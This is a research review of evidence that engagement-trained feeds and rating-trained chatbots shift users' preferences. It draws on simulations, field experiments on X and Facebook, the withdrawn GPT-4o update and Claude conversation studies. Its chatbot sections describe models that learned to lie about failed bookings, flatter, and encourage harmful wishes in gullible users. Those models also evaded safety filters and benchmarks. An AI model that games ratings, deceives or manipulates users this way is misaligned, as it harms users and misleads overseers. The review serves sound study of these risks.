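Most research on this kind of influence on real people concerns recommender systems, because billions of people already use them and companies train them on user behavior. Russell's argument that social media feeds make their users more predictable in order to get clicks contains three claims, from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that feeds change their users. The second is that users who change in this way then engage more with the feed. The third is that the system makes these changes *because* they raise engagement, and would behave differently if they didn't.

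A feed full of cookery videos might get someone interested in cooking. That change lowers engagement if the person closes the app to go and cook, and raises it if they stay to watch more videos. But even if engagement rises, the feed might have shown the same videos anyway, because they were the ones the person was most likely to click on at the time.

### Training a feed on engagement

A social media company has far more posts than any user could read. It therefore records what people did with earlier posts, trains a model to predict what each user will do with new ones, and ranks the new posts by those predictions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's algorithm as of April 2023. It predicted ten types of engagement, such as retweeting a post, replying to it (even angrily) or lingering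 on it for at least two minutes. Users' responses to the chosen posts then become training data for the next version of the model.

A model like this predicts only the response to the next post. Reinforcement learning treats recommendations as a sequence, so it can also credit a post for what the user does later. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes this ability to maximize long-term value as the main attraction of reinforcement learning. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, cite research in which reinforcement learning produced significantly more engagement than earlier methods, and note that Facebook had begun to use it. Carroll and colleagues also report large gains in practice from work led by YouTube and Meta.

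With the longer horizon, training can favor changes in the user that increase reward only later. Companies can also favor such changes without reinforcement learning. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms run experiments to find which version of a ranking algorithm keeps users coming back. Selecting algorithms this way could work like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests.

### Simulated users who could be polarized

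Kasirzadeh and Evans used a small simulation to test whether a recommender would learn to change its users. The recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. At the start, the strong left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The moderate left-wing user clicks on 30% of left-wing articles, 25% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. The recommender isn't given these percentages; its only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on.

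The researchers also let the users change. Each right-wing article multiplies a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles the same way, and the centrist never changes. The rule simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing a lot of content from the opposing side can make people more polarized.

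To see why a recommender might exploit this, suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, because the user clicks on 10% of right-wing articles and 40% of left-wing ones. But it raises their chance of clicking on each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%, which gains 0.04 clicks each time. The recommender therefore gains clicks overall if at least eight left-wing articles follow. With these numbers, it gets the most clicks by provoking the user early, and the user reaches the ceiling after seven provocations.

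Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, and it learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user articles that user liked. The strategy also generalized to users the recommender had not encountered in training.

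All three claims hold in this simulation, but the researchers built two of them into the users, who change when they see opposing articles and click more once they have changed. The experiment itself showed that an ordinary learning algorithm learned to get more clicks by changing users in this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a useful test. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In such a world, there would be no reason for a recommender to keep showing right-wing articles to a user it had identified as left-wing.

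The recommender gained few extra clicks by polarizing users. A simple policy of recommending at random for the first ten articles, then sticking to whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks, though its random opening would also have polarized users a little by chance. Yet Q-learning settled on the polarizing strategy each time the researchers repeated the training. A company in this position could have avoided polarizing its users while losing almost no clicks, but it would not have learned from its click totals that the recommender was polarizing them.

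Sparr's thesis followed this work with a simulation in which the rewards were designed to encourage a recommender to manipulate users' political beliefs. This is a different danger because the designer wants the change. Sparr presents it as a possible future use of such systems and doesn't try to show that anyone is doing it.

### Forecasting a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues (2022) ask how a company could find out a recommender's effects on users before releasing it. They represent each user's taste and each item of content as a direction on a circle. Engagement is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Users see a selection of items and tend to choose those closest to their taste.

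Tastes change because users find it convenient to like what they expect to see. At each step, they expect future selections to resemble whatever was most common in the last one, and they weigh their present taste against tastes that would make that content more enjoyable. This is a mild version of adaptive preferences. A user whose feed is full of football comes to expect football, and so would enjoy the feed more by liking it.

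A real company can't observe tastes, only what it showed people and what they chose. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. From a user's history, the network estimates how likely each possible taste is. An assumed rule about how people choose then turns these estimates into a prediction:

chance of choosing an item = sum, over all tastes, of (chance of that taste, given the history) × (chance that someone with that taste chooses the item)

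Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it make a selection, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. They average over many runs to find the tastes the recommender would probably produce.

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the forecast with how people's tastes would develop if they knew about all the available content and had full control over the process. Since no such people exist, the researchers compare it with how tastes change under a recommender that picks items at random, and call these changes *natural preference shifts*. Natural-shifts reward uses the same idea, but with no system at all instead of a random feed.

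Their penalized objective values each chosen item three times and adds up the results:

score = engagement by present taste + engagement by starting taste + engagement by natural taste

Suppose a user starts at 130 degrees and would naturally have drifted to 80, but the recommender has moved them to 270 and now shows them items at 270. The first term is 1, because the items match the user's current taste. The second is about −0.77 and the third about −0.98, so the total is about −0.75. If the recommender had left the user at 130 degrees and shown matching items, the terms would have been 1, 1 and about 0.64, for a total of about 2.64, so the recommender no longer gains by moving the user.

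The table gives session totals for three recommenders. The short-sighted one maximizes only immediate engagement, the second uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the session, and the third uses reinforcement learning with the penalized objective.

| Measure | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Penalized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement by present taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
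| Same items by starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same items by natural taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, allowing for rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

By the sum, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalized one. The first comparison is more informative, because the penalized recommender's lead is expected: the researchers trained it to maximize the same sum they used to judge it. The top row shows that the penalty reduced the engagement achieved by reinforcement learning by 30%, although the paper describes the loss as slight. This left engagement lower than with the short-sighted recommender, so a company that had adopted reinforcement learning to get more engagement would lose the whole benefit by adding the penalty.

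Carroll and colleagues made the simulated users' choices less random around two points on the circle, especially at 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes lay there. They started all users near 130 degrees, well away from 270, which gave the recommender a strong incentive to shift their tastes. They say they chose this set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on that incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. The short-sighted recommender, which training did not reward for later engagement, also moved users towards 270 degrees, though less strongly. So even a clear shift in real users' tastes would not establish that training had rewarded the recommender for causing it.

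The neural network's forecasts were least reliable for the harmful recommender, where a company would need them most. When the researchers trained an unpenalized recommender against the network instead of the simulated users, the network made the recommender look better than it was, estimating its sum at 7.17, more than twice the true sum of 3.36. The network still ranked the recommenders in the right order, which would be enough to choose between these.

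### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on real users of X, formerly Twitter. The experiment was possible because X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts a user followed, and the algorithmic feed reordered these and added posts from other accounts. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

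Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore tested both switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and switching it off for algorithmic-feed users. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on. None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant.

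| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
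| Follows any political activist's account | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

The intervals for switching on are wide, and several come close to zero, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but the effects are in the same direction. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

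Neither switch had a detectable effect on people's wellbeing, which party they identified with, or *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. People did change their views on current questions. This difference makes sense over seven weeks, since someone can form an opinion about a new criminal investigation much faster than they can stop identifying with a party.

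Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two switches to the accounts that people follow. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organizations were 58% less common. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off will keep seeing posts from the accounts they followed while it was on.

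This explanation fits the evidence well, but the two experiments involved different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and may have reacted differently for reasons the survey didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control over what they read. Turning the algorithmic feed on and later off for the same people would test the explanation more directly. The researchers also had data on followed accounts for only 2,387 participants.

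Part of the change was in which accounts people followed, rather than in their opinions. A person can follow an activist with one tap, and that continues to affect what they see without any further recommendation. Follows could therefore help produce the lasting change assumed by the theorem about long horizons, in which a person never changes back. But the theorem applies only if the changed person also engages more, which this experiment doesn't establish.

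Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.25). But the average post in that feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and more popular posts could have held people's attention without changing them. The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects like these can depend on a platform owner's preferences. They also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Neither explanation requires the algorithm to have gained anything from changing people's views.

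### Why the Meta experiments found nothing

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed what users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In separate experiments, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed less content from politically like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. The chronological feed lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

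Meta's experiment with the chronological feed took the algorithm away from people who had already lived with it, as did one half of the experiment on X. Removing it had no effect in either case, but this doesn't show that feeds don't change people's politics. If years of recommendations had already shaped whom Facebook users followed, a few months without the algorithm would not reveal what those years had done. It is also possible that Facebook's algorithm never had much effect. Meta's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no group of users who were new to the algorithm.

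Another possibility is that the researchers working with Meta tested the wrong changes to the feed. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the team behind a later experiment, suggests that the results most likely differed because the teams tested different algorithms. Ordering posts by date and showing fewer reshares are general changes that may leave much of the hostile political content in place.

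### Re-ranking hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run on X without the company's cooperation. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds before they appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

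People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Participants also felt angrier and sadder while reading a more hostile feed, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

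This is good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about each other, at least for a week. It doesn't conflict with the lack of an effect on polarization in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. That experiment compared X's two existing feeds, while this one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, a much more targeted change than X's users could make by choosing a different tab.

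It is less clear whether hostility raises engagement. The early version of the paper reports no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog's description of the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment using a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, which moved up or added posts such as constructive comments, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook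 and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

If polarized users were reliably more valuable to a platform, a ranking that made them less polarized should have reduced the time users spent on all three platforms. Instead, time spent on X increased. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing algorithm doesn't always strike the best balance between engagement and benefit to society. Still, the effects are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, perhaps because some of the rankings replaced posts they valued with news or with opinions that surprised them.

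Neither experiment can show whether people engage more once they have been changed, because each changed both the posts and the people at once. Someone may spend longer on X because the new posts are more interesting that day, or because months of such posts have made them more curious about politics, and total time spent can't distinguish the two.

### Whether people want what the feed selects

A feed that gets a lot of engagement may not satisfy its users. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to judge the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, shuffled together. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it.

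Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed more anger and more hostility to the other party, and participants said they made them feel worse about that party. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, even though it chose political tweets that participants liked less.

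If the algorithm had made users easier to satisfy by getting them to like the politics it showed them, regular users should have rated its political tweets at least as highly as the others. They rated them lower, which suggests that the feed had not made them content with its political tweets. The evidence is indirect, since Milli and colleagues observed each selection at one moment and did not track how anyone's tastes had changed. It is also consistent with Russell's version of the worry, in which users become more predictable without becoming any happier.

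The researchers then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had seen by what that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want therefore fixes one fault in engagement ranking but may worsen another, at least when choosing among so few tweets.

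### Testing whether engagement is the cause

The field experiments support the claim that feeds change at least some of people's opinions and feelings. They don't establish whether the changed people engage more, and none of them tests whether a real system made the changes because they increase engagement.

To find out whether users engage more after a feed has changed them, researchers could randomly give two groups different feeds for several months and then show both groups the same posts for a week. If one group clicked on 12 posts in 100 and the other on 10, the difference would have to come from the people, since the posts were the same. The researchers would have to choose the posts themselves, because even a chronological feed would differ between groups that had come to follow different accounts. They would also need surveys before and after to tell a change in political interest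 from a habit of clicking. They could probably do all this with a browser extension, without a platform's help.

Finding out why a recommender changes its users' preferences requires access to its training. The definition from Kasirzadeh and Evans compares the policy the system learned with the policy it would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A company could only approximate the second policy, by changing the training data. It could train one copy of its recommender as usual, giving each recommendation credit for the same user's later clicks. For a second copy, it could use the later clicks of a different user who started with similar tastes but saw other posts, so that this copy would gain nothing by changing anyone's preferences.

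The two copies would also differ in harmless ways. For example, the second would no longer have an incentive to avoid clickbait that disillusions people later. Stronger evidence would be posts that only the first copy shows, that get fewer clicks today, and that move people towards tastes that later make up for the lost clicks. The right-wing articles in the simulation fit this description. A company could look for the same pattern in its existing logs, but it would first have to rule out that the system was showing unfamiliar posts to learn what a user likes.

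Outside researchers can run few experiments on recommender systems. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's social media research centre, notes that experiments on a platform's features generally require its collaboration, which companies rarely give. Researchers can use browser extensions to reorder posts without the platform's help, but not to retrain the system behind the feed. A platform can also change its algorithm during an experiment without the researchers knowing.

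## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Recommender systems mostly infer people's opinions of a post from their behavior, whereas a chatbot company can ask its users. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each reply, and some companies use these ratings in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which various reward signals score the model's new responses to a prompt. No user has rated these responses, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their ratings.

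A user's rating resembles final reward because it comes after the conversation has had its effect. If a chatbot talks someone into an idea over ten messages and they then press thumbs-up, the rating reflects the views they ended up with. The same is true on a smaller scale when users rate a single reply, since they have already read it. Keeping conversations short therefore doesn't remove the incentive to change users' views.

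Companies also pay annotators to judge responses, and annotators can be misled too. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users often tell a chatbot a lot about themselves, so training can favour different approaches for different people.

### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings would produce *feedback gaming*, getting good ratings by influencing the rater instead of doing the task well. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.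 They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the well-rated behaviour more likely and the badly rated behaviour less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model. This method doesn't need two answers to the same question, so it suits the separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect.

Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied them in the fourth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

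| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, change the subject or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as trying smoking | The good experience that simulated users had if they took the step | Leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
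| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, although it often went directly against the model's safety training.

### Lying, agreeing and changing what people want

The behaviours in the table raise ratings in different ways. When the model falsely told users that it had booked their flight, it changed their beliefs but not their preferences. They couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they rated the model long before they would have reached the airport.

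In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly agreed with what users already wanted or thought. Someone who arrives hoping for permission to use drugs will rate permission highly, so the model could earn a high rating without changing that person's preferences. Its encouragement might still strengthen the wish.

The booking assistant provided the clearest case of changing what someone wants. After failing to make a booking, it sometimes questioned whether the user should travel at all, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in that weather. Priya's assistant similarly talked her out of wanting a garden. A user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to complain about not getting one. A remark about the weather may change only what the user believes about the trip, and not how they rank sunny and rainy holidays. The incentive is the same either way, because the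 assistant gains once the user stops wanting the booking.

The advice setting also involved changing what users wanted to do, since they were undecided at the start. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful step.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Many real people would rate a therapist badly for encouraging them to use drugs. The researchers therefore divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do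 this when the descriptions distinguished the groups without mentioning gullibility.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable users give sound advice a thumbs-up, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users give one to encouragement. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 79.0% of users, and one that encourages everyone gets it from 11.6%. A chatbot that encourages only the gameable users and gives everyone else sound advice gets it from 80.2%. To the company, the rise of about one percentage point would look like a modest improvement in the product.

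Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. After training with 2% gameable users, the model's scores barely changed on public tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations drawn from the training situations, but usually only the company can access these.

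### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. This had little effect on harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have underestimated the problem.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

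In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, a lie users would soon have discovered. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking by trying to change what they wanted, which the filter was less able to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

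Williams and colleagues also prompted the trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The models nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, although their training had not involved written reasoning. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the models intended to manipulate anyone. But it suggests that developers shouldn't count on a model's stated reasons to reveal the problem.

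The main limitation is that the users were simulated and the researchers decided which behaviour some of them would reward. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit gameable ratings, but not how many real people give such ratings. The main model was also small, although harmful behaviour increased in the same way in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make the behaviour worse. Højmark and colleagues later found reward-seeking in o3, a much more capable model, but the grader was a program.

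### Training on real users' hearts

Meta ran similar training with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used "love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from its Meta AI chatbot. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

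They compared three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The replies became more cheerful, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye for no reason, in some cases at the end of every reply. People often give a heart when a conversation is ending, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training had therefore favoured goodbyes, even when the user hadn't finished.

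Since the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the experiment is good evidence that training on real users' reactions changes a chatbot's behaviour in ways that earn more of those reactions. It doesn't show that the users' preferences changed, because someone may give a heart to a warm goodbye without wanting anything different afterwards. The reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, so training on hearts alone would have done little to discourage pleasant falsehoods.

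### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

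Positive signals from users also led OpenAI to release the update. In a trial, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this choice between versions could have favoured the more flattering model even if OpenAI had left the ratings out of training.

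The episode shows that a major company used users' ratings as a reward and came to regard them as part of the problem. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, or measurements of whether users' preferences or beliefs had changed.

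### How Claude's users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for signs of such changes in real conversations. It used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The models' ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

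The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The usual cause was excessive agreement. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the chatbot confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

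Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When harm seemed to have occurred, conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs were still rated better than average, but those in which users had acted against their values, or made judgements out of line with them, were rated much worse.

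We would expect this if people penalise only the influence they notice. Some users sent a message the chatbot had written, regretted it at once and said it didn't sound like them. But most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to complain. If developers trained directly on these ratings, they would discourage harm that users come to regret but might encourage harm that users don't recognise.

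The evidence is only correlational, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies. People who seek confirmation may also rate replies more generously. Ratings are also only one part of training. Sharma and colleagues took one of Anthropic's preference models, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much. The model didn't show the apparent preference for such replies found in users' raw ratings, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

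### Flattery after a quarrel

Experiments can show whether flattery itself causes such changes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how readily 11 leading models took a user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

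The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who had used the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. In those experiments, neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply significantly changed these results.

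Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, report that participants in the live chats rated the flattering chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on their ratings would therefore have favoured the chatbot that left them less willing to apologise.

The live-chat experiment compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show what people would have thought if they had talked to neither. Part of the difference may come from the non-flattering chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. Participants also answered straight after the conversation, and someone who feels sure of themselves then may still apologise the next day.

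### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

A trial in Britain measured what people wanted separately from what they enjoyed. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of a Llama model by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

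At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the formal ones. But those with the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of about 6 points over the month, and this sadness grew over time. At the end, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to this intention a month later.

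Using the relationship-seeking versions for four weeks produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health compared with using the formal ones. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, one more person would show this pattern.

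Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people say they want. It measured intentions and feelings, though, not whether people later used AI companions. The average rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

A developer who compared the trial's versions after one conversation would overestimate how much people would like the friendlier ones later. Waiting a month would correct much of the error, but the friendlier versions would still be rated higher. Moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed to people most, and the typical model released in 2025 was slightly below that level, so developers could probably raise their ratings by making models a little more relationship-seeking.

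### A shift in values that soon faded

A chatbot can also influence people when nothing rewards it for doing so. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered study from September 2026 of 200 American adults. Participants read three real dilemmas, one at a time, that set someone's own interests against other people's. One was whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values.

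For the second dilemma, 150 participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with this group, the chatbot users shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. Most of the shift came from giving more importance to achievement and power, and raw ratings of concern for others fell little. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences between the groups were close to zero.

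The conversations therefore seem to have changed which values were prominent in people's minds, rather than their lasting preferences. The shift could still affect decisions people make right after talking to a chatbot. The study didn't test whether daily conversations would keep renewing the shift or eventually make it last. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect could come from the extra time spent on the dilemma.

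Rahman and colleagues also asked people to rate the chatbots, and found no significant link between these ratings and how far people's values shifted. With only 150 people, they could have missed a weak link. But their result suggests that training on ratings would have done little to encourage the shift, which looks more like a side effect. Removing ratings from training might therefore do nothing to prevent it.

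### What developers say they optimize for

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A few days later, it said its reward signals try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when trials with users looked good.

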